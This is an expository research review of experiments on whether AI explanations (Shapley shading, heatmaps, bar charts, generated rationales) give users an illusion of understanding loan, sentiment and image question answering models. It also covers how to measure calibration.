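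The judges could score only what people wrote, and people may know more than they write. Körner and colleagues offered vouchers for the best performance in Study 2, but gave everyone the same chance of winning one in Study 3. Some of the difference in the judges' scores may therefore be due to effort. Scores on questions with right and wrong answers, like Lawson's pictures of bicycles or a simulation task for users who have explained an AI model in their own words, would depend less on how much people are willing to write.

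Ratings can also stay too high after people explain. In Study 1, some of the people who imagined choosing a flatmate explained procedures, such as tying a tie or cooking pasta. They rated their knowledge at 4.43 before explaining and 4.22 afterwards, while the judges gave their explanations 3.88. Ratings for procedures did not fall significantly in that study.

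## A loan-risk model explained with Shapley values

Before 2021, several researchers had suggested that AI explanations give users an illusion of explanatory depth, but none had published an experiment on it, according to Chromik's dissertation, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (2021). Chromik and colleagues then adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, replacing the zippers and helicopters with the loan-risk model and its table of shaded cells, and the single diagnostic question with a test of eight predictions.

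### The model and the table

Participants played a private lender on a crowd-lending platform that was testing whether its shaded table helped people learn how the risk predictions worked. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree sorts applicants by a series of simple questions, so a person could follow one tree, but following all 100 would be much harder.

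Chromik and colleagues trained the forest on 614 loan requests from a public dataset, using seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependants. It correctly classified 83% of the requests they had held back for testing. About 32% of borrowers defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default would have been right about 68% of the time.

Five of the seven facts have two possible values, one has three and one has four, so the model can distinguish 384 kinds of applicant. The table showed 16 requests at a time. Stronger shading meant a larger Shapley value, and pointing at a cell displayed the value. Users could also sort the columns, load another 16 requests, or make up an applicant and see what the model would predict. By making up applicants, a patient user could run the model on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

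The software picked 16 requests, made up of four correct predictions of default, four false alarms, four defaults the model had missed and four correct predictions of repayment. The model had therefore predicted default for half of the borrowers on the screen, a higher share than usual, and a lender who estimated the usual risk from the table would probably have overestimated it.

### Ratings at each stage

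People rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The experimenters told them that at level 1 a person can name the facts the model uses and what it predicts. At level 4 they understand which facts matter more than others, and at level 7 they also know how much each value matters and how the facts interact. The invented model from earlier, for example, reacts only when a missed payment and a temporary job occur together. Someone at level 4 would know that both facts matter, and someone at level 7 would also know that neither matters without the other.

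Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107, all with degrees, did the study online on their own. The online group first spent five minutes with a table that showed predictions but no shading. Both groups then explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and answered the prediction questions. At the end they saw their answers beside the model's, with the shading for each case and a total score.

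| Rating given after | Online mean | Online, lowered their rating | Moderated mean | Moderated, lowered their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without shading | 4.33 | First rating | No such stage | No such stage |
| Exploring the shaded table | 4.75 | 50% raised it | 4.60 | First rating |
| Writing an explanation | 4.61 | 25% | 3.95 | 48% |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.63 | 19% | 4.10 | 18% |
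| Seeing their score | 3.64 | 67% | 3.73 | 45% |

The online group's ratings rose after the shaded table and fell after the score, and both changes were statistically significant. The moderated group's ratings fell significantly after writing and again after the score. Between the shaded table and the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their rating by at least a point. Chromik and colleagues concluded that people who rely on Shapley explanations have the illusion of explanatory depth.

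### Why writing lowered ratings in only one group

After writing, the moderated group's ratings fell by 0.65 points, a little over half a standard deviation and about the same as in the 2002 experiments. The online group's ratings fell by 0.14 points, which was not significant. A shortage of participants can't explain that result, because the online group was more than twice as large as the moderated group.

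Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. They had expected a moderator's presence to make people think carefully, and people working alone to rely on quick impressions. Moderated participants did spend longer on the task, averaging 9.8 minutes exploring the shaded table and 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes online. Someone who has explored the table for under four minutes may have observed too little to notice that her explanation contradicts it. On this view, writing an explanation corrects people's sense of how well they understand only if they are willing to work at it.

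That is plausible, but participants were not randomly assigned to have a moderator, and the groups differed in other ways. A student on a video call with a researcher has more reason to sound modest than someone working alone. The moderated group had also skipped the unshaded table, so its fall was between a first and second rating, when people tend to lower their ratings anyway. This probably explains only a small part of the fall. In Meyers and colleagues' experiments, people who just copied out a description of a bedroom lowered their ratings by 0.15 and 0.19 points. The online group's ratings fell by a similar amount, 0.14 points, so writing an explanation may not have changed how well they felt they understood.

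Answering the prediction questions did not significantly lower ratings in either group, probably because participants had not yet seen which of their answers were wrong. Lawson's participants were in the same position after drawing bicycles.

### Rules drawn from single borrowers

Six of the moderated participants talked aloud as they explored the table. They scanned the colours for anything odd. Most then built their reasoning around an outlier, a borrower for whom one fact had an unusually strong effect. They often copied that borrower into the tool for made-up applicants and changed one fact at a time. This is a sensible way to investigate a model. All six participants realised that the facts interact.

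Participants had trouble turning what they had seen into something they could remember. One concluded that "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and added that this made no sense, having missed that another fact, such as the borrower's gender, also played a part. Some assumed that an effect always runs in one direction, so that if two dependants raise the risk, having none must lower it. When they found a borrower who broke the pattern, they called the AI illogical. Some said they found it hard to tell when an outlier justified a general rule. When they later had to write their explanations, some relied on these anecdotes and on the colours they remembered.

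Even accurate shading for each borrower could lead to a wrong rule. Outliers also attract attention because they are unusual, which makes them a poor basis for predicting the next applicant. Six people are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but other studies have found similar ones. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, report that users over-generalised from explanations, and that those who inferred more than the explanations showed were overconfident. The explanations that people found easiest to understand were more likely to mislead them in this way. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants made the same mistake as the lender who subtracted 15 points from 62%. They took the size and sign of a feature's contribution to show what changing that feature would do.

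In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik tried to prevent such generalising with a new display for a similar model trained on the same loan data. The display showed how much each fact's Shapley value varied across borrowers, and used an orange circle to warn users not to generalise from very unusual cases. Of the sixteen people who tried it, eleven rated their understanding at 4 or more, but only six of those eleven then predicted the model's output with smaller errors than random guessing would give. Nobody used the display without the warnings, so the result doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

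### How much the prediction scores show

The 2021 test had eight questions. In six, participants placed an applicant's predicted risk in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or the lowest risk. Random guessing would give an average of just under 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, both significantly better than chance.

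Random guessing is a low standard here, because the model's answers to the six band questions were 0%, 11%, 29%, 68%, 69% and 100%. Two of these fall in the lowest band, so someone who always ticked 0–20% would get two right. Guessing on the two non-band questions would raise their expected total to 2.67, about the same as the online average of 2.66. That average therefore requires very little knowledge, though there is no evidence that anyone answered this way.

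The size of people's errors is better evidence that they knew something. Online answers were off by 1.22 bands on average and moderated answers by 1.07, whereas ticking the same band every time would give an average error of at least 1.5. So people could tell some risky applicants from safe ones. They may not have learned this from the shading or even the model, since anyone who knows that people with bad credit records default more often could make some of the same distinctions.

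Low scores also don't prove that the ratings were too high, because a lender could correctly rate herself a 4 and still get most of the questions wrong. At level 4, she claims only to know which facts matter more than others. Placing an applicant within a 20-point band requires knowing roughly how much each fact matters and how the facts combine, which is closer to level 7.

The reactions to the scores are more convincing. Online participants lowered their ratings on average even when they got five of the eight questions right, so they had presumably expected to do better. They were also more confident in their answers than the moderated group, although their errors were larger. Many of them seem to have overestimated how well they could predict the model.

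It is harder to say whether this was the illusion of explanatory depth in particular. Rozenblit and Keil separated it from general overconfidence by comparing devices with facts, procedures and stories, but Chromik and colleagues included no such comparison. Most of the drop in the online group's ratings came right after a poor test result, which might lower people's ratings of their knowledge of almost anything. But the moderated group lowered its ratings after writing, before it had seen any score, and this result most closely matches the original experiments.

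### The missing group without explanations

The online group's rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is the only evidence in the study that explanations increase felt understanding. Everyone saw the unshaded table first, so extra time with the model may explain some of the rise. People also got the tools for loading more requests and making up applicants at the same time as the shading, and either tool could have made them feel they understood more. But people tend to give higher ratings the first time, which would have hidden part of any rise.

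People in the online group already felt they understood the model fairly well before they saw any explanation. Their first rating was 0.69 points above their last, and seeing the shaded table raised it by another 0.42. If the last rating was roughly right, more than half of the overestimate came before the explanations. We can't assume the rest was all illusion, because people may have learned something from the shading.

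Everyone who took the prediction test had already seen the explanations, so the study can't show that the shading failed to improve predictions or that it amplified the illusion.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) describes an experiment on a similar subject. Four groups of 100 French adults imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. As a control, the first group got no explanation. The second got a bar chart of Shapley values, and the third read two counterfactual explanations, about the amount and the length of the loan. The fourth saw a simpler model in full, as a table of points for each answer on the application. All participants rated their understanding before they were tested.

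| | No explanation | Shapley values | Counterfactuals | Points table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they understood the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.90 |
| Knew whether two facts had counted for or against them (out of 2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Agreement that they could predict another loan decision (1–7) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |
| Predicted the effect of two changes to the application (out of 2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |

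The Shapley chart made people feel more able to predict another decision (*p* = 0.04) but barely changed how well they did so (*p* = 0.8). This is what we would expect if the chart amplified the illusion of explanatory depth. A small benefit might have gone undetected, but the 0.22-point loss in the counterfactual group was statistically significant, so a gain of that size from the Shapley chart would probably have been significant too. The counterfactual group is an even clearer example of amplification, because its members felt better able to predict but predicted worse.

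The same chart did help people say which facts had counted for or against them, and on that question their felt understanding rose less clearly (*p* = 0.07) than their test score (*p* < 0.01). Whether the chart amplified the illusion therefore depends on the kind of understanding being tested. Reading the direction of a bar is easy. But one of the prediction questions was what would happen if the applicant had life insurance instead of a car. A chart about an applicant with a car doesn't contain the answer, so someone who realised this should not have felt more able to predict.

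John-Mathews explained only one decision to people and asked them only two prediction questions, so the result may not apply to lenders who can compare many borrowers. Practice could also matter. One participant who talked aloud in the 2021 study said that doing the task again would lead to "a much better understanding." Chromik and colleagues gave participants the answers only at the end, after their last prediction.

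*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports an experiment in which 335 participants had this kind of practice. They learned to predict the answers of a model that classified wines, forests or people's incomes from five facts. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases, seeing the model's answer after each one, and then took a test. Those who practised with feature attributions generally predicted the model's answers better than those who practised without any explanation, even when the test cases came without attributions. This suggests that they had learned something about the model and were not just adding up the bars they were shown.

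The comparison has weaknesses. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare the groups directly, and the pattern of significant results varied between the three datasets. People who practised with attributions also predicted each practice case twice, before and after seeing the explanation, which gave them more time with each case. A third of those who signed up never took part because they failed questions that checked whether they understood the task.

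## A sentiment classifier explained with heatmaps and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues asked people for 20 predictions, many more than either loan experiment, and gave some groups no explanations. To measure how well people felt they understood the model, they wrote a new questionnaire and tested it on other people first. They did this partly because ratings in earlier experiments had been a poor guide to how well people could predict a model's output.

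### Highly rated explanations that did not help

Hase and Bansal ran one of those earlier experiments with 32 students who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the network's behaviour around one input with a weighted sum of features and shows the weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that makes the same output very likely when it holds. A decision-boundary explanation edits the input step by step until the output flips, and a prototype explanation shows a similar example. A composite explanation combines the other four.

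Students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table shows their average ratings and the percentage-point change in correct predictions once they had explanations.

| Explanation | Rating, film reviews | Change, film reviews | Rating, incomes | Change, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
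| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

For incomes, the explanation with the highest rating was also the only one that clearly helped (*p* = 0.01). But the composite had the second-highest rating and hardly helped, and for film reviews LIME had the highest rating but improved predictions by only one point. Most of these changes have a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so the order of the methods could easily be different in another sample. Hase and Bansal also grouped the same answers by type of test, and found that prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (*p* = 0.03). Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

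A student could reasonably rate an explanation highly and still wrongly predict the network's output for an altered sentence. For example, the network judged the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help with this prediction. Across all the kinds of explanation, 7 of 13 answers were right.

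Hase and Bansal tested this link by comparing each rating with whether the student then predicted the changed version correctly. For film reviews, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 went with anything from 2.9 points fewer correct predictions to 5.2 points more. The range for incomes was almost the same. They warned that this did not show that ratings and predictions were unrelated. The experiment was too small to exclude a difference of 5 points per step, which over the six steps from 1 to 7 would mean about 30 points more correct predictions at the top rating than at the bottom one.

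### Six statements about predictability

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate the explanation rather than their own ability to predict. Schuff and colleagues suspected that ratings of that ability might track predictions better. They first asked 20 online workers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned, unprompted, being able to predict it.

Answers from another 20 workers suggested two reasons why someone might feel unable to predict a system. The person may not have seen enough of it (epistemic uncertainty), or it may behave randomly (aleatory uncertainty). More observation helps only with epistemic uncertainty, since even a person who knows exactly how a die works can't know what the next roll will be.

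Schuff and colleagues wrote 60 statements and cut them to six, using expert reviews, interviews and a trial with 200 people. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. Two statements are about having seen enough of the system's responses, such as "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." Two are about consistency, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." The other two are about predictability in general.

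The trial also tested whether scores fall when a system is harder to predict. Each person saw one of five versions of an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Scores averaged about 2 points higher for the most predictable version than for the most random one, so people noticed randomness in this setting. Answers to the six statements correlated so strongly (0.80 on average between any two) that a single score is enough for most purposes.

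### A classifier that adds up words

For the main experiment, another 200 people learned to predict how a classifier would label restaurant reviews. The classifier looks up each word's score in a list of positive and negative words, adds the scores, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Few people would build a sentiment classifier this way today, but Schuff and colleagues chose it because its labels depend only on the word scores, so showing those scores cannot misrepresent the model. With a language model, the method used to produce the explanations could itself have made them misleading.

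The classifier also makes mistakes that a user can learn. It labels "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive, and it labels "Not bad!" negative. A heatmap makes the mistake with "don't" fairly easy to work out, because it colours "not" and "like" in the first sentence but only "like" in the second. A user who notices this can predict that "Wouldn't recommend." will come out positive. However, the heatmaps and bar charts showed only how much each word counted, not whether it had pushed the total up or down.

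Six groups of 25 people saw the classifier with heatmaps, bar charts or no explanation, and half of these groups could also test the classifier on their own sentences. Two more groups of 25 saw noisy versions, which added a random number to each word's score, so the same sentence could get different labels. These two groups had no explanations and could not test their own sentences.

All participants studied 20 labelled reviews, predicted how the classifier would label 20 new ones, and then filled in the questionnaire. They rated themselves only once, unlike the lenders, who did so at every stage. The classifier mislabelled ten of the new reviews, so someone who judged only whether each review was positive would get ten right, the score expected from guessing.

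### The effects of format and noise

| What varied | Felt predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation format | Changed (*p* = 0.03) | No significant change (*p* = 0.24) |
| Random noise | No significant change (*p* = 0.67) | Fell (*p* < 0.01) |

Noise had the more striking effect. The published estimates imply that people got about 15 percentage points fewer predictions right with medium noise and 17 points fewer with high noise, or roughly three fewer reviews in 20. Yet they felt the classifier was, if anything, slightly more predictable.

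Schuff and colleagues suggest that this may be an illusion of explanatory depth. People have their own opinion about whether a review is positive, and may mistake it for knowledge of the classifier. They have no such opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A, which would explain why they noticed the randomness in the trial with shapes. But the randomness was also easier to see there, since the same shape could appear next to both letters in a short list. Only a few of the 20 reviews appeared twice, and the classifier labelled "Average food at best." as positive even without noise, so one more odd label would hardly stand out. The experiment also doesn't show whether a heatmap would help people notice the noise or make them overlook it, because the groups with noise had no explanations.

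The effect of format came mainly from a difference between heatmaps and bar charts. Among people who did not type in their own sentences, felt predictability was 0.30 points higher with heatmaps than with bar charts (*p* = 0.01), about a third of a standard deviation. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps raised it by 0.22 points (*p* = 0.06) and bar charts lowered it by 0.08 (*p* = 0.44). A separate test found that bar charts lowered it significantly (*p* = 0.047), which is hard to reconcile with the 0.08-point estimate. Heatmaps may therefore make people too confident, or bar charts may make them not confident enough, and Schuff and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results.

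Either format could mislead, even though both display the same numbers. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length affects how important readers think it is, even when the heatmap shows its importance explicitly. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same with Wikipedia text and a different attribution method, and that capital letters also had an effect. Bar charts have a known problem too. When a bar shows an average, people tend to think values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above its top. Schuff and colleagues suspect that this makes readers underestimate how important a word was, and recommend filling the rest of each bar with a second colour.

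The advantage of heatmaps disappeared among people who typed in their own sentences. Their felt predictability was about 0.1 points lower with heatmaps than with bar charts. However, about a fifth of the people who could type in sentences never did, and the analysis grouped them with those who couldn't. The comparison is therefore partly between more and less curious people, so it doesn't establish that trying out sentences corrects a false impression.

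The analysis may also have hidden part of the effect of format or exaggerated it. It compared people with the same level of trust in the classifier and the same score on another questionnaire, which also asks about understanding and predictability, but an explanation may well change both scores. The 0.30 points are the difference after adjusting for those scores, not the difference between two groups' averages.

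The experiment also doesn't show that explanations failed to help. Compared with people who had no explanations, people with heatmaps got an estimated 5 percentage points more predictions right, and those with bar charts 4 points more. The margin of error for heatmaps runs from about 1 point worse to 11 points better. Heatmaps may therefore have given no benefit, or they may have helped people get two more predictions right out of 20, which would be a worthwhile improvement. This result is inconclusive in the same way as Baer and colleagues' comparison of shading that was 100% and 85% accurate.

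### Trust and worse predictions

Across all 200 people, the correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. Yet felt predictability significantly predicted correctness (*p* = 0.01) in a statistical model that also included trust, the time people took and several other variables. In the same model, higher trust was associated with fewer correct predictions.

These results are compatible because people who felt more able to predict the classifier also tended to trust it more (*r* = 0.56). Suppose each extra point of felt predictability goes with one more correct prediction, and each extra point of trust with one fewer, when the other rating is held fixed. Someone who is a point higher on both ratings then gets the same number right as someone a point lower on both. The simple correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions can therefore be close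 to zero, even though people who feel more able to predict the classifier do predict it better than others who trust it equally.

Users who trusted the classifier more predicted its labels less accurately, probably because of the reviews in the test. A trusting user expects the classifier to label "Wouldn't recommend." correctly, but it mislabels that review and half of the others. If it had labeled about 95% of reviews correctly, the same trust would have produced very accurate predictions. The result is therefore weak evidence that trusting users understand AI systems less well in general.

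People with heatmaps trusted the classifier less than otherwise similar people with bar charts (*p* = 0.005) or no explanation (*p* = 0.004). The classifier was so bad that this may have been the right response. The result also means that an explanation can make people feel better able to predict a system without making them trust it more.

Schuff and colleagues emphasise that felt predictability predicted correctness but correctness did not predict felt predictability (*p* = 0.14). This difference comes from the flexible curves they fitted, since the two tests would give identical *p*-values in an ordinary linear regression with the same other variables. It is therefore not evidence about which one influences the other.

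### Measuring calibration

Overestimation and correlation are separate aspects of calibration, so a correlation of 0.05 does not mean that people overestimated how well they could predict the classifier. Two invented groups of four users illustrate the difference. Each user predicts the classifier's output on 20 reviews, then estimates how many predictions were right.

| | Expected correct | Actually correct | Average overestimate | Correlation |
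|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Group B | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 14, 12, 10, 8 | 0 | −1 |

Everyone in group A is overconfident, but their estimates rank them correctly. Group B is perfectly calibrated on average, but its most confident member is its worst predictor. Which group an experimenter would prefer therefore depends on whether they reported only the average, which favors group B, or only the correlation, which favors group A.

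Correlations also depend on how much people's understanding really differs. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings of the explanations, including how well people felt they understood the AI, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with correct predictions when the shading was fully accurate. With less accurate shading, most of the correlations were close to zero. But in the group with the least accurate shading, scores had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and guessing on 20 questions would produce about 11. Nearly all the variation in that group could have been luck, which ratings can't predict. The group with 85% accurate shading provides stronger evidence, because its standard deviation was 18 points. Some people there had clearly learned more than others, but their ratings still didn't reflect it.

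Asking for confidence in each prediction shows whether a person knows which of her answers to doubt. Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of ten predictions and 50% sure of each of another ten. She expects 9 + 5 = 14 correct answers. If she gets nine of the first ten and five of the others, her confidence matches her accuracy in both groups. If she gets seven of each, she still has 14 correct and an overestimate of zero, but her confidence doesn't help her identify the wrong answers. *Calibration Research* (Bol and Hacker, 2012) describes a similar student who expects 85% on a test and gets 85%, but was confident about the wrong items. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) calls the overall level of confidence bias and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity. Someone who is guessing can't tell which of her guesses are right, and Fleming and Lau note that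 sensitivity tends to be lower on harder tasks.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports all these measures from one experiment, in which 246 people answered 20 logic questions with help from ChatGPT. The experiment tested how well people judged their own answers, not how well they understood ChatGPT. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right but had got 13.0. The correlation between estimates and scores was 0.32. People were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, averaging 82 and 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. If you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person and picked the one they were more confident in, you would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

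Fernandes and colleagues could subtract scores from estimates because both were numbers of questions. A 7-point rating does not allow this, because nobody has defined how many correct predictions each rating stands for. The gap therefore depends on how we convert the rating and the score to percentages, and no conversion is the correct one. Suppose a user rates her understanding at 6 out of 7 and predicts 14 of 20 reviews correctly, which is 70%. If we treat a 6 as six sevenths, or 86%, she seems to have overestimated by 16 points. But the scale starts at 1, so a 6 is five sixths of the way up, or 83%, and the overestimate shrinks to 13 points. If we also account for guessing, which would get ten right, her 14 is only 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and the overestimate becomes 43 points.

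A common solution is to standardise both measures, as *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* does in a study of learning. The experimenter converts each person's rating and score into standard deviations from the group's average, then subtracts one from the other. This can identify who is more overconfident than the rest of the group. But it sets both averages to zero, so the average overestimate is also zero, even in group A, where everyone is overconfident. *Metacognitive knowledge and experience across multiple cognitive domains in euthymic bipolar disorder* avoids some of this problem by having people rate how they would do compared with healthy people of their age, from −3 for "profoundly below average" to 3 for "superior", and scoring the tests against the same standard.

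The questionnaire on predictability has no such standard. The average score in the main experiment was 5.39, between "generally agree" and "agree". Someone who gets 14 of 20 reviews right could honestly agree that she can tell which responses the system will "likely" give. The experiment therefore can't show whether people overestimated themselves, or by how much.

Differences between groups can still show whether an explanation amplifies the illusion. Suppose users without explanations expect 13 correct predictions and get 11, while users with explanations expect 16 and get 12. The explanation has amplified the illusion because it raised expectations by three but performance by only one. If the users without explanations had expected 15, the explanation would have raised both by one. It would not have amplified the illusion, even though users with explanations would still overestimate their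 performance by four. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people looking at visual AI explanations. Higher ratings alone can't show amplification, because they could come from learning, amplification or both.

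## An image question answering system that was denied colour

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge an AI system's abilities instead of their own understanding. The systems answered questions about images and gave a reason for each answer. For half of the items, Sieker and colleagues secretly turned the image grey before the system processed it, but showed participants the original in colour. They expected the explanations to help participants notice that the system had no access to colour.

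### The items and the ratings

The 160 participants were native English speakers with normal colour vision, and each judged 32 of the 128 items. Half of the participants saw only the image, the question and the system's answer, and the other half also saw the system's explanation. Half of the items used everyday photographs, and the rest used computer-generated scenes with a few simple objects, such as metal cubes and rubber balls.

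For each item, participants first said whether the answer was right. They later rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the system correctly recognises shapes, colours and materials, understands the general scene, and is competent overall.

Sieker and colleagues used only items that a system had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grey, so that they could attribute each wrong answer to the missing colour. The answers came from three systems published between 2018 and 2023. Two of these combine an image encoder with a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the results may not hold for current systems.

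People without explanations would see only a wrong answer, so Sieker and colleagues predicted that they would rate all the system's abilities about equally low. People with explanations should see that colour was the problem, and so rate colour recognition below the other abilities and no higher than people without explanations did. They might still rate the system's overall competence higher than the other group did, because an explanation could show that it recognised shapes and materials.

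### One photograph in colour and in grey

One photograph of trees and grass came with the question "What season is it?" The system answered "summer" for the colour version, because the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. It answered "fall" for the grey version, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

Someone who sees only the answer "fall" can tell from the green grass that it is wrong. She may suspect a problem with colour, since people often judge the season by the colour of the leaves. But the system might instead have ignored the shadows, or never learned what autumn looks like.

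The explanation gives her more evidence, but some of it is misleading. The trees really are green, so the system appears to recognise colours. A careful reader could still notice that green trees are a reason to doubt that it is autumn, which the system doesn't seem to have considered. She could also notice that the system wrongly described the grass as dry, an easy mistake to make in a grey photograph, where fresh grass and straw can look alike. She might then guess that the system answered "green" because trees usually are. To check, she could ask about something whose colour is hard to guess, such as a parked car. But participants couldn't ask their own questions, and one photograph isn't enough to rule out the other possibilities.

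For one generated scene, the question was whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal objects. Given the grey image, the system answered yes, because there was "a large yellow shiny cylinder" as well as two metal spheres and a metal cube. Given the colour image, it correctly answered no and reported no large yellow shiny objects. A participant could therefore spot a colour mistake in the explanation for the grey image. But the system had also concluded that one yellow object outnumbers three metal ones, so she could equally attribute the wrong answer to its counting.

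A system without access to colour could have exposed the defect by leaving out colour words or naming the wrong colours. Sieker and colleagues suggest that the systems instead guessed plausible colours from the question or the context. In the generated scenes, 59 of the 64 questions contained a colour word that the system could repeat.

### Higher ratings for wrong answers

The table averages the ratings over the four combinations of system and image type.

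| Rating from 1 to 5 | Grey image, answer only | Grey image, with explanation | Colour image, answer only | Colour image, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

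When the system had only a grey image, people with explanations rated all its abilities higher, including colour recognition, in all four combinations. Participants rated colour recognition below the other three abilities, by an average of 0.37 points with explanations and 0.26 without. The explanations may have helped people slightly to single out colour, while also leading them to overrate the system's colour recognition.

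The explanations didn't persuade people that the wrong answers were right. Participants called 88% of the grey-image answers wrong when they saw no explanations and 90% when they did. On average, they rated the explanations' fit with the image at only 1.8 out of 5, but their fluency at 3.4. Fluent writing may have made a good impression even on people who could see that the content was false. Participants who saw explanations also had to rate their fluency just before rating the system's abilities, which may have strengthened the impression.

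The results for colour images don't support Sieker and colleagues' conclusion that explanations generally make a system seem more competent, however well it performs. When the answers were right, explanations hardly changed the ratings of the four abilities, and the rating of overall competence fell from 4.48 to 4.29, a statistically significant drop. Most of the drop came from one system whose explanations participants found less convincing. This fits earlier research that Schuff and colleagues cite, in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the accuracy of an image classifier.

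*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations did not improve people's opinion of an AI assistant. In the experiment, 270 Reddit users saw the assistant's comments on a post about COVID-19 vaccines, with or without a panel that gave reasons for the comments. The panel did not make the assistant seem more intelligent (*p* = 0.77). A quarter of those shown the panel did not report seeing any explanation, which may have weakened its effect. Mao and colleagues had also checked the assistant's output for accuracy, so explanations may improve people's opinion of a system mainly when its answers are bad.

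Not all of the higher ratings for grey images were mistakes. Without colour, the systems may still have recognised shapes and materials nearly as well as before. Someone who had diagnosed the defect perfectly might therefore have rated colour recognition at 1 and the other abilities above 4. By that standard, explanations made people's ratings more accurate for three abilities and less accurate only for colour. However, nobody measured how well the systems recognised shapes in grey images. The four ratings also rose by similar amounts, between 0.46 and 0.64 points, which looks more like people forming a better general impression of the systems than diagnosing the defect.

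### Overrating a system and overrating one's understanding of it

Thinking that a system is competent is different from thinking that one understands it. An airline passenger may believe that autopilots are very reliable and know that she couldn't explain how they work, while someone who has studied the sentiment classifier that adds up word scores may understand it completely and think it is terrible. The illusion of explanatory depth is a mistake about one's own understanding. Sieker and colleagues found that participants overrated the system's colour recognition, but did not ask them how well they understood the system, so we can't tell whether they also overrated their understanding.

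The first mistake can lead to the second. Someone who believes that the system recognises colours will expect it to tell a ripe tomato from a green one. If she is sure of this, rather than just guessing, she is also overestimating how well she can predict the system. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by asking how confident she is in her judgement of each of the system's abilities. The questionnaire already let participants answer "I don't know" instead of giving a rating. If participants who saw explanations chose this option less often, that would suggest they felt they understood more.

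### Finding a hidden defect

Finding the defect tests understanding, because someone who knows that the system has no access to colour can answer one of Ylikoski's what-if questions. For example, she can say that the system would probably still answer "fall" if the grass were brown and equally bright. Planting a defect also means that the experimenter knows the correct diagnosis, which is often hard to establish for faults that were not planted.

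On this reading, the explanations did little to improve participants' understanding when it was tested. But participants didn't rate how well they felt they understood the system, so the study can't show whether the explanations amplified the illusion.

The study's design also made the defect harder to find. Each participant saw items from all three systems, with grey and colour inputs mixed, but the instructions described a single AI system. Someone who had seen this system get colours right in half of the items could reasonably conclude that it usually recognises them. Sieker and colleagues mixed the items so that participants wouldn't get used to one pattern. As a result, the ratings show what people inferred from single items, but can't show whether someone who used one broken system for a week would work out what was wrong with it.

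A person can also fail to find a defect because the explanation hides it. If a system has no access to colour but writes that the trees are green, a user who believes it has trusted a misleading explanation, but she hasn't necessarily overestimated how deeply she understands the system.

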